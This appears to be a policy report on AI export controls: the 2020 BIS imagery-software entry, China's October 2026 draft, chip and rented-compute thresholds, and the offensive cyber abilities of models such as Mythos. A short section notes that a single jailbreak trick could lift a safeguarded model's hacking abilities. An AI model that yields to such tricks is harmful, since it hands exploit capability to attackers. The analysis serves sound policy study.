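BIS imposed this control through the 0Y521 series, a temporary part of the control list. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020) explains that BIS created the series in 2012 for items that warrant control but don't yet have a classification number. The Defense and State Departments had to agree, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Comments Requested on New Export Licensing Rule Affecting Imagery Analysis Software*. BIS did not use section 1758 for this control and was still studying AI under that section, as Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) points out.

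The entry covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network that is good at finding patterns in images, to analyze satellite pictures and similar data. Learn Export Compliance's *BIS Publishes Interim Rule for Adding Controls on Imagery Analysis Software* (2020) introduces the wording. The software also had to do all of the following:

- give users a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples
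- adjust the positive examples to a standard scale, color and rotation
- train the network on the examples
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants to find mobile missile launchers. The analyst marks some launchers and some ordinary trucks in old satellite pictures, and the software uses these examples to train a neural network to tell them apart. The network can then search a whole province for launchers. A developer could tell from the product's manual whether the software had these features, so the entry was about as easy to apply as any definition of AI software is likely to be.

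The entry still covered some products that have little to do with missiles. The same tool can count roofs for an insurance company. The entry also covered "point clouds", three-dimensional maps made of measured points, which self-driving cars use to recognize what is around them. Braverman and Wong (2020), in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*, warned that some software for autonomous vehicles could need a license.

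The entry also missed any program that did everything on the list but took typed commands, because it had no graphical interface. It missed general tools for training image networks because they were not specially designed for satellite images. A finished network that already recognized missile launchers also seems to have been exempt, since it had no interface and no longer trained anything. This gap is strange because the finished network is what an adversary's air force would most want.

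The definition also soon began to go out of date. In October 2020, researchers at Google published the vision transformer, which analyzes images without a convolutional network. A developer who switched to the new design would no longer have been subject to the control, even if the product found launchers as well as before or better.

In January 2021, BIS extended the control to January 6, 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). Items in the 0Y521 series revert to the catch-all class EAR99 unless BIS extends the control again or gives them a permanent entry. BIS didn't later write a series of similar entries for other uses of AI.

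### China's draft of October 2026

China has made the most detailed attempt to define AI capabilities for export control. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The ministries took comments until November 15, and companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the revised list takes effect.

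Rong Zhihui (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, an article for a Chinese magazine, sets out the main thresholds. A large model needs to meet only one of the three tests in the table, while a fast decision-making agent has to meet all of the conditions in its row. (An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, typically by using other software.)

| Technology | Level at which the draft would restrict exports |
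|---|---|
| Large models | 10^26 FLOP of training compute, or 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models |
| Planning by agents | Breaks a task into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy, and completes 90% of the steps |
| Groups of agents | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | At least 200 outside tools, with the right one chosen 90% of the time, and 90% success at combining three or more |
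| Fast decision-making agents | At least 20 steps of decisions or 10 agents at once; a delay of at most 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units; and better than 90% of humans at standard games |

The first two tests for large models are easy to apply. A developer knows exactly how many parameters, or weights, its model has, and it should have a good estimate of the training compute. Some US rules have used the same figure of 10^26 for training compute.

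The ranking is harder to use. Rong reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the size limit but is among the world's top ten. But different comparisons rank models differently, and a developer's position also depends on what its competitors do. A company could need a license to export a model ranked tenth, then no longer need one days later because a competitor had released a better model.

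Ranking models makes some sense as a rough measure of foreign availability. If foreigners can get ten better models, restricting the eleventh achieves little. But the eleventh is still as useful to an attacker as it was before the better ones appeared, and some of the ten may be closed models that the attacker can't obtain.

The draft exempts models whose weights are already public, and Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026) reports that future open releases could get automatic licenses. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also excludes access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for another company's software to send requests to a hosted model.

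Rong puts ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from Baidu, above the size limit. Baidu would need to apply for a license to install it on a Malaysian company's servers, but could expect an automatic license to publish the weights for everyone, including that company. This makes little sense as a way to contain a dangerous ability.

It makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a company that developed a popular agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The announcement's registration requirement fits this account, since it covers selling a technology, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign owner take control of it. A parameter count may be good enough for that purpose,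 because the government only has to identify models that were expensive to build.

The ministry also cites security, saying it wants to keep AI that writes malicious code away from criminals and other hostile groups, according to CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026). In August, Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that Beijing was moving toward reviewing open releases of frontier models for security and keeping the most sensitive models inside China. Automatic licenses don't fit that plan very well, unless officials use the applications to examine models before release.

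### One model, many uses

Control lists have traditionally separated military goods from civilian ones by their design. This works for a missile guidance unit, which has few other uses, but it works badly for a general model, which nobody specially designed for any one task. For example, Legion LegalTech ran a platform for lawyers on Fable, the same model that officials feared as a hacking tool.

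The Chinese draft addresses part of this problem by regulating agents according to who uses them. It would prohibit exports of high-performance agents designed or mainly used for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure, while an equally capable agent for online shops would only be restricted. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is China's "AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, defends this approach because the same technology deserves stricter treatment in sensitive uses. That is reasonable, but it leaves the capability undefined. With a license, a foreign army could buy the shopping agent and use it to manage military supplies.

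Cyber skills are even harder to define, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same ones. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, but only restrict those for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an intruder in. A bank using a model to find such flaws in its payment system would run the same search as a thief, and their actions would differ only afterwards, when the bank repairs the flaw and the thief writes a program to exploit it.

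The draft's line between finding flaws and writing malicious code follows this difference and is probably the best one available. But the two activities overlap, because security staff often write an attack program to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing urgently. A strong general model can also do both, so a literal reading could make it prohibited and restricted at once. The ministries presumably mean dedicated tools, but then neither entry would cover the general model, which would remain just as useful to the thief.

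### The same model with more tools or more attempts

Regulators can measure a chip's speed once, and it stays the same. What a model can do depends on how somebody sets it up.

China's limit of 200 tools shows why a capability is hard to define. The tools are outside programs, such as a web browser or a database, and an agent's developer decides how many to connect. A company could export an agent with 150 tools and leave the customer to add another 50. The agent would then meet the threshold, even though its model hadn't changed.

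An agent that completes each step 90% of the time and one that does so 99% of the time both pass the planning test, but they can perform very differently on long tasks. If failures are independent and the agents can't notice and correct their mistakes, the first finishes a 20-step task only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20), and the second about 82%. The success rate also depends on the task. Almost any agent can complete 90% of the steps needed to book a meeting room, but far fewer of those needed to break into a power company.

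Allowing more attempts can also change the result. If a model breaks into a test network in 20% of its attempts, it will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. This helps an intruder, who knows immediately when an attempt has worked. It wouldn't help with many other jobs, where somebody has to work out which of the ten answers is right. A regulation that sets the limit at "50% success" therefore has to specify the number of attempts, and probably the time, computing budget and instructions too.

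A model's capabilities can also change after export, because whoever holds its weights can train it further, for instance on a collection of programs that exploit known flaws. The exporter tests the model as shipped, so the test doesn't measure dangerous capabilities that the buyer adds later. BIS could require exporters to estimate what a skilled buyer might achieve, but they would have to predict the work of people they don't know, and it would be hard to hold them responsible in court if they were wrong.

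Yuyuan Tantian argues that governments can at least check developers' results, because testing a model costs far less than training one. This is true and important for enforcement, but two testers will get the same result only if they use the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. Yuyuan Tantian also reports that, although the draft contains many numbers, Chinese companies are now mainly interested in whether clearer operating instructions will follow.

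### Abilities behind a safeguard

Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. A tester who asked Fable to break into a computer would usually have got a refusal, while a Project Glasswing partner who asked Mythos might have got a working method.

If a rule measured the product as customers received it, Fable might have passed and Mythos failed. That would be fair to the developer and encourage it to build good safeguards. But one successful trick, such as the one Amazon's researchers found, could move Fable across the threshold overnight, without any change to the model.

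The alternative is to test the model with its safeguards switched off. The result would be more stable and would show what a thief could do with stolen weights. But regulators would then treat Fable the same as Mythos, however good Fable's filters were, and a developer would get no credit for improving them. Safeguards should count for little when the customer receives the weights and can remove the safeguards, and for considerably more when the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

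### Definitions that age

Two lawyers who worked on the Chinese draft told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical limits for some AI entries kept changing in the few months between the first version and the published one, to keep up with the industry. The Ministry of Commerce has promised to keep adjusting the list and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

Frequent revision is the obvious remedy, but it would make it harder for companies to plan products years ahead. If the limit changed every few months, an exporter couldn't tell today what would need a license next spring, which is also a problem with the private letters. The notice process in section 1758 would also slow revisions, unless Commerce can keep relying on interim controls as it did in June.

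Updating a rule can also mean lowering its size limit. A regulator who wants to control a skill has to do this when smaller models acquire what once required a huge one, and the rule then covers many more models. If the aim is to protect a national lead, the regulator will raise the limit instead. The Chinese ministry's promise to drop outdated technology fits the second aim much better than the first.

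### Early arguments for narrow controls

In 2020 Carrick Flynn, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software. Flynn thought they were unlikely to work because the software was easy to copy and widely published, and considered the equipment for making advanced chips a much better target, since only a few companies could build it.

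Policy mostly followed this path. The October 2022 controls covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and BIS never enforced the one control it wrote for model weights. The spread of open-weight models also supports Flynn's doubts about software. Rong reports that two Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, have open versions. Whatever definition BIS chose, a US control on models of similar ability would do poorly on the first factor in section 1758, foreign development.

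But a narrower entry doesn't help when a model's dangerous and harmless skills are in the same file. The argument for narrow software controls assumed that dangerous AI would come as specialized products, like the program for finding objects in satellite pictures, and that a regulator could leave general-purpose software alone. That was a natural assumption in 2020, but by 2026 the US government was worried about the hacking skills of a model that customers also used for legal work.

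The best closed models are also better suited to control than the software of 2020 was. At that time, researchers published most of their methods, and others could reproduce them cheaply. A frontier model's weights are secret and extremely expensive to reproduce, so a license requirement could at least stop a developer from handing them over. This strengthens the case for control under the third factor, effectiveness, but only while no foreign laboratory can match those weights.

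## How well do computing thresholds stand in for capability?

Testing a capability requires a finished model, and the result depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts the tester allows. Regulators have mostly set thresholds on computing power instead, because companies know how much is involved in advance. Nvidia knows how fast a chip is before selling it, a data center's operator knows how many chips a customer is renting, and a developer has to budget for a training run months before it starts.

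Computing is also connected to ability, because models trained with more of it get better at predicting text, and do so fairly predictably. But that pattern holds for text prediction overall, and a developer can't tell from the size of a training run whether a model will be good at a specific task, such as hacking into a power company.

US rules have set computing thresholds for single chips, data centers and models. The thresholds for chips and data centers measure computing speed, while the one for models counted the total operations used in training. Many of the problems with the data center limit come from this difference.

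### How BIS measures a chip

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. Product datasheets usually count both already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. The calculation uses the theoretical maximum speed, and a chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

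Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives almost exactly the same TPP. That is why the formula includes the bit length: a manufacturer can't change the score much by choosing which speed to quote. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. BIS ignores that shortcut.)

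Exporters complained that they could calculate the 2022 version of BIS's computing measure in several ways. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS acknowledged that its instructions had been inadequate and rewrote them.

TPP leaves out two other things that matter a lot in practice. *Memory bandwidth* is how quickly a chip can fetch data from its own memory. *Interconnect speed* is how quickly it can exchange data with other chips, which is important in training because thousands of chips must keep sharing their results. The table gives all three for some well-known chips, using the manufacturers' specifications.

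| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Main chip-to-chip link (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | about 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | 1,800 |

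The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. In January 2026 BIS addressed this by setting two limits in its more lenient policy for China, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and MI325X fall within both limits, while the B200 exceeds both. Applicants must also report interconnect speed, memory capacity and peak power use, but the policy doesn't limit these.

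The MI325X falls below the TPP limit of 21,000 by less than half a percent, and the rule names it as an example of a qualifying chip. BIS seems to have set the limit to fit products it had already decided to allow. That is a legitimate way to write a rule, but it means the limit doesn't mark a level at which chips become dangerous.

### From the A800 to the H20

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both the equivalent of a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 barely met both thresholds. Nvidia's A800 and H800 had slower links, which put them below the interconnect threshold, but their processors were no slower. An H800 could do more than three times as much arithmetic per second as the A100, which BIS had restricted.

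Slow links make training harder, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024, describes how the company scheduled the work so that its H800s kept calculating while data moved between them. BIS had already concluded in its 2023 rule that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training.

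The 2023 revision dropped the test for interconnect speed and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also introduced *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimeters (counting only silicon made with modern manufacturing methods). BIS added this measure to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many smaller chips.

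If Nvidia split the H200's design into four separate chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could buy four and link them. The main control would still cover all four, because it applies to any data center chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter. The H200's processor measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 19.4, and each of the four smaller chips would have the same density.

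BIS also created a lower tier, 3A090.b, for chips that a sufficiently rich organization could still use to train large models. A data center chip belongs there if it has either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits neither description. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points short of 2,400. Its density is about 2.9 because it uses the same large processor as the H100 with many of the cores switched off. The same TPP on a processor smaller than 740 square millimeters would have put the H20 in the lower tier.

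After BIS dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia could also give the H20 links of 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice as fast as the H800's. Each revision closed one workaround but left room for another. BIS still limited what Nvidia gained from this workaround, because the H20 performs less than a sixth as many operations per second as the H800 it replaced.

The chip thresholds can also be too broad. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300 and falls under the 2023 control. BIS had tried to spare such products by excluding chips not designed or marketed for data centers, but the exclusion covered only chips with a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower card for Chinese gamers.

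### Why a slow chip can run models well

The 2023 thresholds were mainly about training, in which arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. But when a finished model runs, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory to write each *token* (a word or part of a word), and it often spends most of its time waiting for them.

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all the weights about 57 times a second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 48 for an H100. Each token requires around 140 billion operations (two per weight), which means the H20 is using less than 3% of its arithmetic speed. The H100's faster arithmetic would therefore not help this user.

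The H100 catches up when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read the weights once and apply them to every waiting request. Computing speed then limits the H20 to about 2,100 tokens a second and the H100 to about 14,000. On these figures, the H20 is faster up to around 44 simultaneous requests, and the H100 becomes much faster as requests increase beyond that. Real systems also have to fetch the text of each conversation from memory, which keeps the H20 faster up to a somewhat higher number of requests.

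TPP rates the H20 at 15% of an H100, but the H20 can be 15% to 120% as useful, depending on the job. Smuggling and sales estimates given in H100-equivalents have the same flaw. China's legally imported H20s counted as 220,000 H100-equivalents, but for running models they were equivalent to considerably more.

The distinction between training and running models has also become less clear. Many developers now train models by having them attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, which is work an H20 does well.

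When the government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or a combination of the two. These criteria described what made the chip useful better than a computing threshold did, but the government sent them only to Nvidia, in private. It added memory bandwidth to its public policy for China nine months later.

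### What 757 chips can do

For rented computing, BIS adds up the TPP of the chips that a data center provides to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS requires a license if the total exceeds 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that share their work over a network count as one.

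An operator can provide up to 757 H200s without a license, since each has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 and the limit is 12,000,000. For the newer B200, the maximum is 333 chips. The limit is low enough to cover large deals. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes an arrangement at a data center in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 72 million, six times the limit.

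The rule is meant to keep rented computing below a level that, in BIS's words, "can be used for training or running" advanced models. It does the first job fairly well. Large training runs mostly use 16-bit numbers, on which an H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Chips also spend time waiting for data. Meta reported using 38% to 43% of its chips' theoretical speed when it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. The time needed for 10^26 operations is then:

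10^26 ÷ (758 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 333 million seconds

That is about ten and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers throughout would cut it to about five years if nothing else slowed down, but no laboratory would spend that long on one model either.

A Chinese company could carry out a smaller training run, such as the one that produced DeepSeek's V3, on rented chips without anybody needing a license. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, excluding earlier experiments. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed, so 757 of them could repeat the run in about five months. DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, from V3. By late 2026, though, a model equivalent to V3 would be well behind the best models.

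Distillation needs far less computing. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between Claude and accounts it linked to three Chinese laboratories. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they would total about 16 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 6.7 × 10^21 operations to train on all of them. Obtaining the answers is harder than training on them, which hardware under the limit could do in about six hours.

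*Fine-tuning*, which means giving a finished model extra training for a particular purpose, can take even less computing power. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model from Alibaba on 1,000 problems, with worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on some competition mathematics. The open model must have had most of the ability already, because 1,000 examples are too few to teach mathematics from scratch. But someone who wants a dangerous skill can often start with a model that has most of that skill, too. With 757 chips, a customer could do about 2,600 such training runs a day.

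The limit does almost nothing to prevent a customer from running a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which need 1,600 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits each. Twelve H200s have just enough memory to hold them, and an operator would probably use sixteen to leave room for the conversations. Within the limit, the customer could run 47 copies. If each copy handled 100 tasks at a time, the customer could have 4,700 agents working around the clock, perhaps looking for flaws in software.

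BIS would have to lower the limit to about 250,000 TPP to stop someone from running even one copy of a model on sixteen chips. Nearly every business customer that rents a few servers would then need a license. A computing threshold can hinder a very large training run without affecting many other customers, because few other jobs are that large. But it can't separate harmful uses of a model from ordinary ones, because running a model for espionage takes no more computing than running it for customer service.

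The limit also doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. A company that rents 758 chips for an afternoon exceeds it, while one that rents 757 for ten years doesn't. Rentals from separate operators aren't added together either, so a customer could stay under the limit by renting 757 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centers. Together, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about a year. Training one model across all ten sites would be difficult, and linking them might make them count as one data center. But a customer who only wants to run models or produce training data doesn't need to link them. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

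It is more tolerable for a computing threshold to cover too much than too little. A Chinese drug company that rents 1,000 H200s to study proteins has to apply for a license, even though its work may have nothing to do with advanced language models. But BIS can approve the application, and it has already exempted systems that recommend products and videos.

The government had recently set a similar threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let sellers ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a license to a customer outside the arms-embargoed countries. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes such quantities as "low amounts of compute that do not present significant national security risks". This threshold was higher because the government trusted those customers more. Neither figure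 is a technical boundary at which computing becomes dangerous.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the only US export control that defined advanced models by training compute. That control, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

Training compute is usually estimated by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. Many models now use only some of their weights for each token, and for these only the active weights count. A model with a trillion active weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. According to Faegre Drinker, the total included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data.

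BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also covered models trained abroad if the data center used advanced chips subject to US controls. The weights remained controlled after fine-tuning or *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. These precautions were sensible because otherwise anyone could have escaped the control with a trivial change to the file.

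For customers from most countries, BIS also expected a cloud company that helped train a model above the computing threshold to ask whether the customer meant to take the weights abroad. The rule treated such training as a warning sign because a file of weights is easy to send.

BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026, so no exporter had to defend a calculation of training compute and no court had to decide what counted as training compute. A dispute would have been harder to settle than one about a chip. A laboratory can measure an H200, but the number of operations used to train a model can't be determined from its weights, so BIS would have had to rely on the developer's records.

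### Cheaper ways to the same ability

A fixed number of operations produces a more capable model each year, as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates, using models from 2012 to 2023, that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. If that rate had continued after BIS published its threshold of 10^26 operations in January 2025, a developer could have matched the capability that threshold represented with about 1.4 × 10^25 operations by December 2026. On 757 rented H200s, that would take a year and a half instead of ten years.

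Ho and colleagues considered any estimate from five to fourteen months plausible, so the saving over that period could be anywhere from threefold to twenty-fourfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) question the whole approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tested important innovations one by one on small models and could explain only a small part of the reported gains. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

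If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers with little computing have benefited less than average from better methods. That would make a threshold more reliable, since the models below it would be catching up more slowly. But neither study measured distillation, which is how a small developer is most likely to catch up.

DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) compares two models with 32 billion parameters. The company trained an open-weight model extensively by trial and error, after which it solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. Another model of the same size, which learned from 800,000 examples prepared with R1, solved 72.6%. Under 4E091, the operations used to train R1 apparently wouldn't have counted toward the second model's total.

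Developers can also use more computing after training by letting a model work longer on each answer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) compared this with training a larger model. With the same total computing, a small model that worked longer on its answers could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, the larger model usually did better. Extra computing after training can therefore raise a model above its apparent level, but the size of the training run still matters.

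In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference scaling could derail regulation based on training compute. He adds that it could make stolen or published weights less valuable, because getting the best results from them would take a lot of computing. That would make controls on chips and rented computing more useful just as controls on training compute became less useful.

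More training compute doesn't always produce a more capable model, even within one company. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training, where the same amount of compute was then producing larger improvements. A license requirement with a threshold between the two models' training compute would have covered only the weaker one.

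All of these errors make the threshold miss capable models. It also catches models that nobody is worried about, such as a huge video generator with no hacking ability, and this problem grows as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

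Lowering the threshold to around 10^25 would keep covering models of the same capability, but it would also add dozens more models. Raising it would keep the list short but exempt more capable models.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for regulators to examine properly. But like the top-ten test in China's draft, it would work better for protecting a lead than for containing a danger.

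### A filter for closer review

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) recommend using computing thresholds as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Regulators would then test those models and base any restrictions on the results. A computing threshold is easier to apply before training begins than almost any other filter, and it exempts the thousands of small developers whose models pose little risk.

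This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because the developer of a wrongly flagged model then has to do only some tests and paperwork. BIS already had something similar for chips. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send lower-tier chips to China after giving BIS 25 days' notice, during which officials could object. The control on model weights was much blunter, since exceeding the threshold triggered a license requirement, with exceptions that depended on the country and on security.

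A compute threshold used as a first filter helps less with capable models that fall below it, because nobody reviews them. Defenders would reply that regulators can update the threshold, and that a low one is practical if the first review is quick. Updating it works against gradual improvements in training methods but works badly against distillation, because a student model can be very small, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover university projects.

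The EU's AI Act has a partial solution. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. An American version could also ask developers whether they had trained a model on the answers of one above the threshold. Honest developers could answer easily, but a Chinese laboratory using fraudulent accounts presumably wouldn't admit it, so the rule would still depend on American companies detecting who was collecting their models' answers.

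## Which capabilities have the strongest case for control?

If a computing threshold only picks out models for closer review, officials still have to decide which abilities the review should look for. The usual candidates are hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, automated AI research, military uses and mass surveillance. Most arguments for controlling one of these start from the damage an adversary could do with it. But a control achieves little if the adversary already has the ability, or can download it from somebody else. Five tests matter:

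- how severe the harm would be
- how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do
- whether the adversary could get an equivalent from a source the control doesn't reach (foreign availability)
- whether anyone could enforce the control
- what it would cost legitimate users

Section 1758 already requires the government to consider factors close to the last three. What a model adds is the hardest to measure because it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

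### Finding and exploiting software flaws

The White House estimated that NotPetya, a 2017 Russian cyberattack that spread far beyond Ukraine, did about $10 billion of damage. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that such attacks relied on software flaws, and that finding them was slow, manual work for years.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, only to its Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic described a leap in the model's skill at finding flaws and at exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives exploit development as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release.

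Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploit development, it combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score and compared that score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

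Some people had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Both models also scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also searching much harder, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

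According to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to about 65 in February and March, when the search used an older Claude model with better supporting software, and then to 423 in April, with Mythos Preview. Both the software and the new model seem to have made a large difference. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves the people who check them a lot of time.

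*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that one of Anthropic's headline success rates for exploits falls from 72.4% to 4.4% without the two easiest bugs. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview acknowledges that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". That is a good reason to ignore the 72.4% figure, but it doesn't overturn Epoch AI's conclusion, which draws on many other tests. The UK's AI Security Institute separately found that Mythos Preview could carry out attacks on test networks that would take professionals days. In one simulated network, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded at all.

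Whether this justifies a restriction depends on what other models can do. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the argument for restricting the model fails if older models can do largely the same things. 80,000 Hours thinks a model's absolute ability matters more than its lead over other models. That is true for a hospital deciding how quickly to install security updates, but an export control can only withhold the difference between the restricted model and the best one an adversary can get elsewhere.

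That difference is still fairly large, though perhaps not for long. CAISI found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model released in July, scored 32.2% on a 41-task exploit development benchmark, compared with 76.2% for leading American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. It never reached the benchmark's hardest goal, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks.

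*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, is less reassuring. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's benchmark of long, realistic attacks. The best closed models first solved some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so about half a year later.

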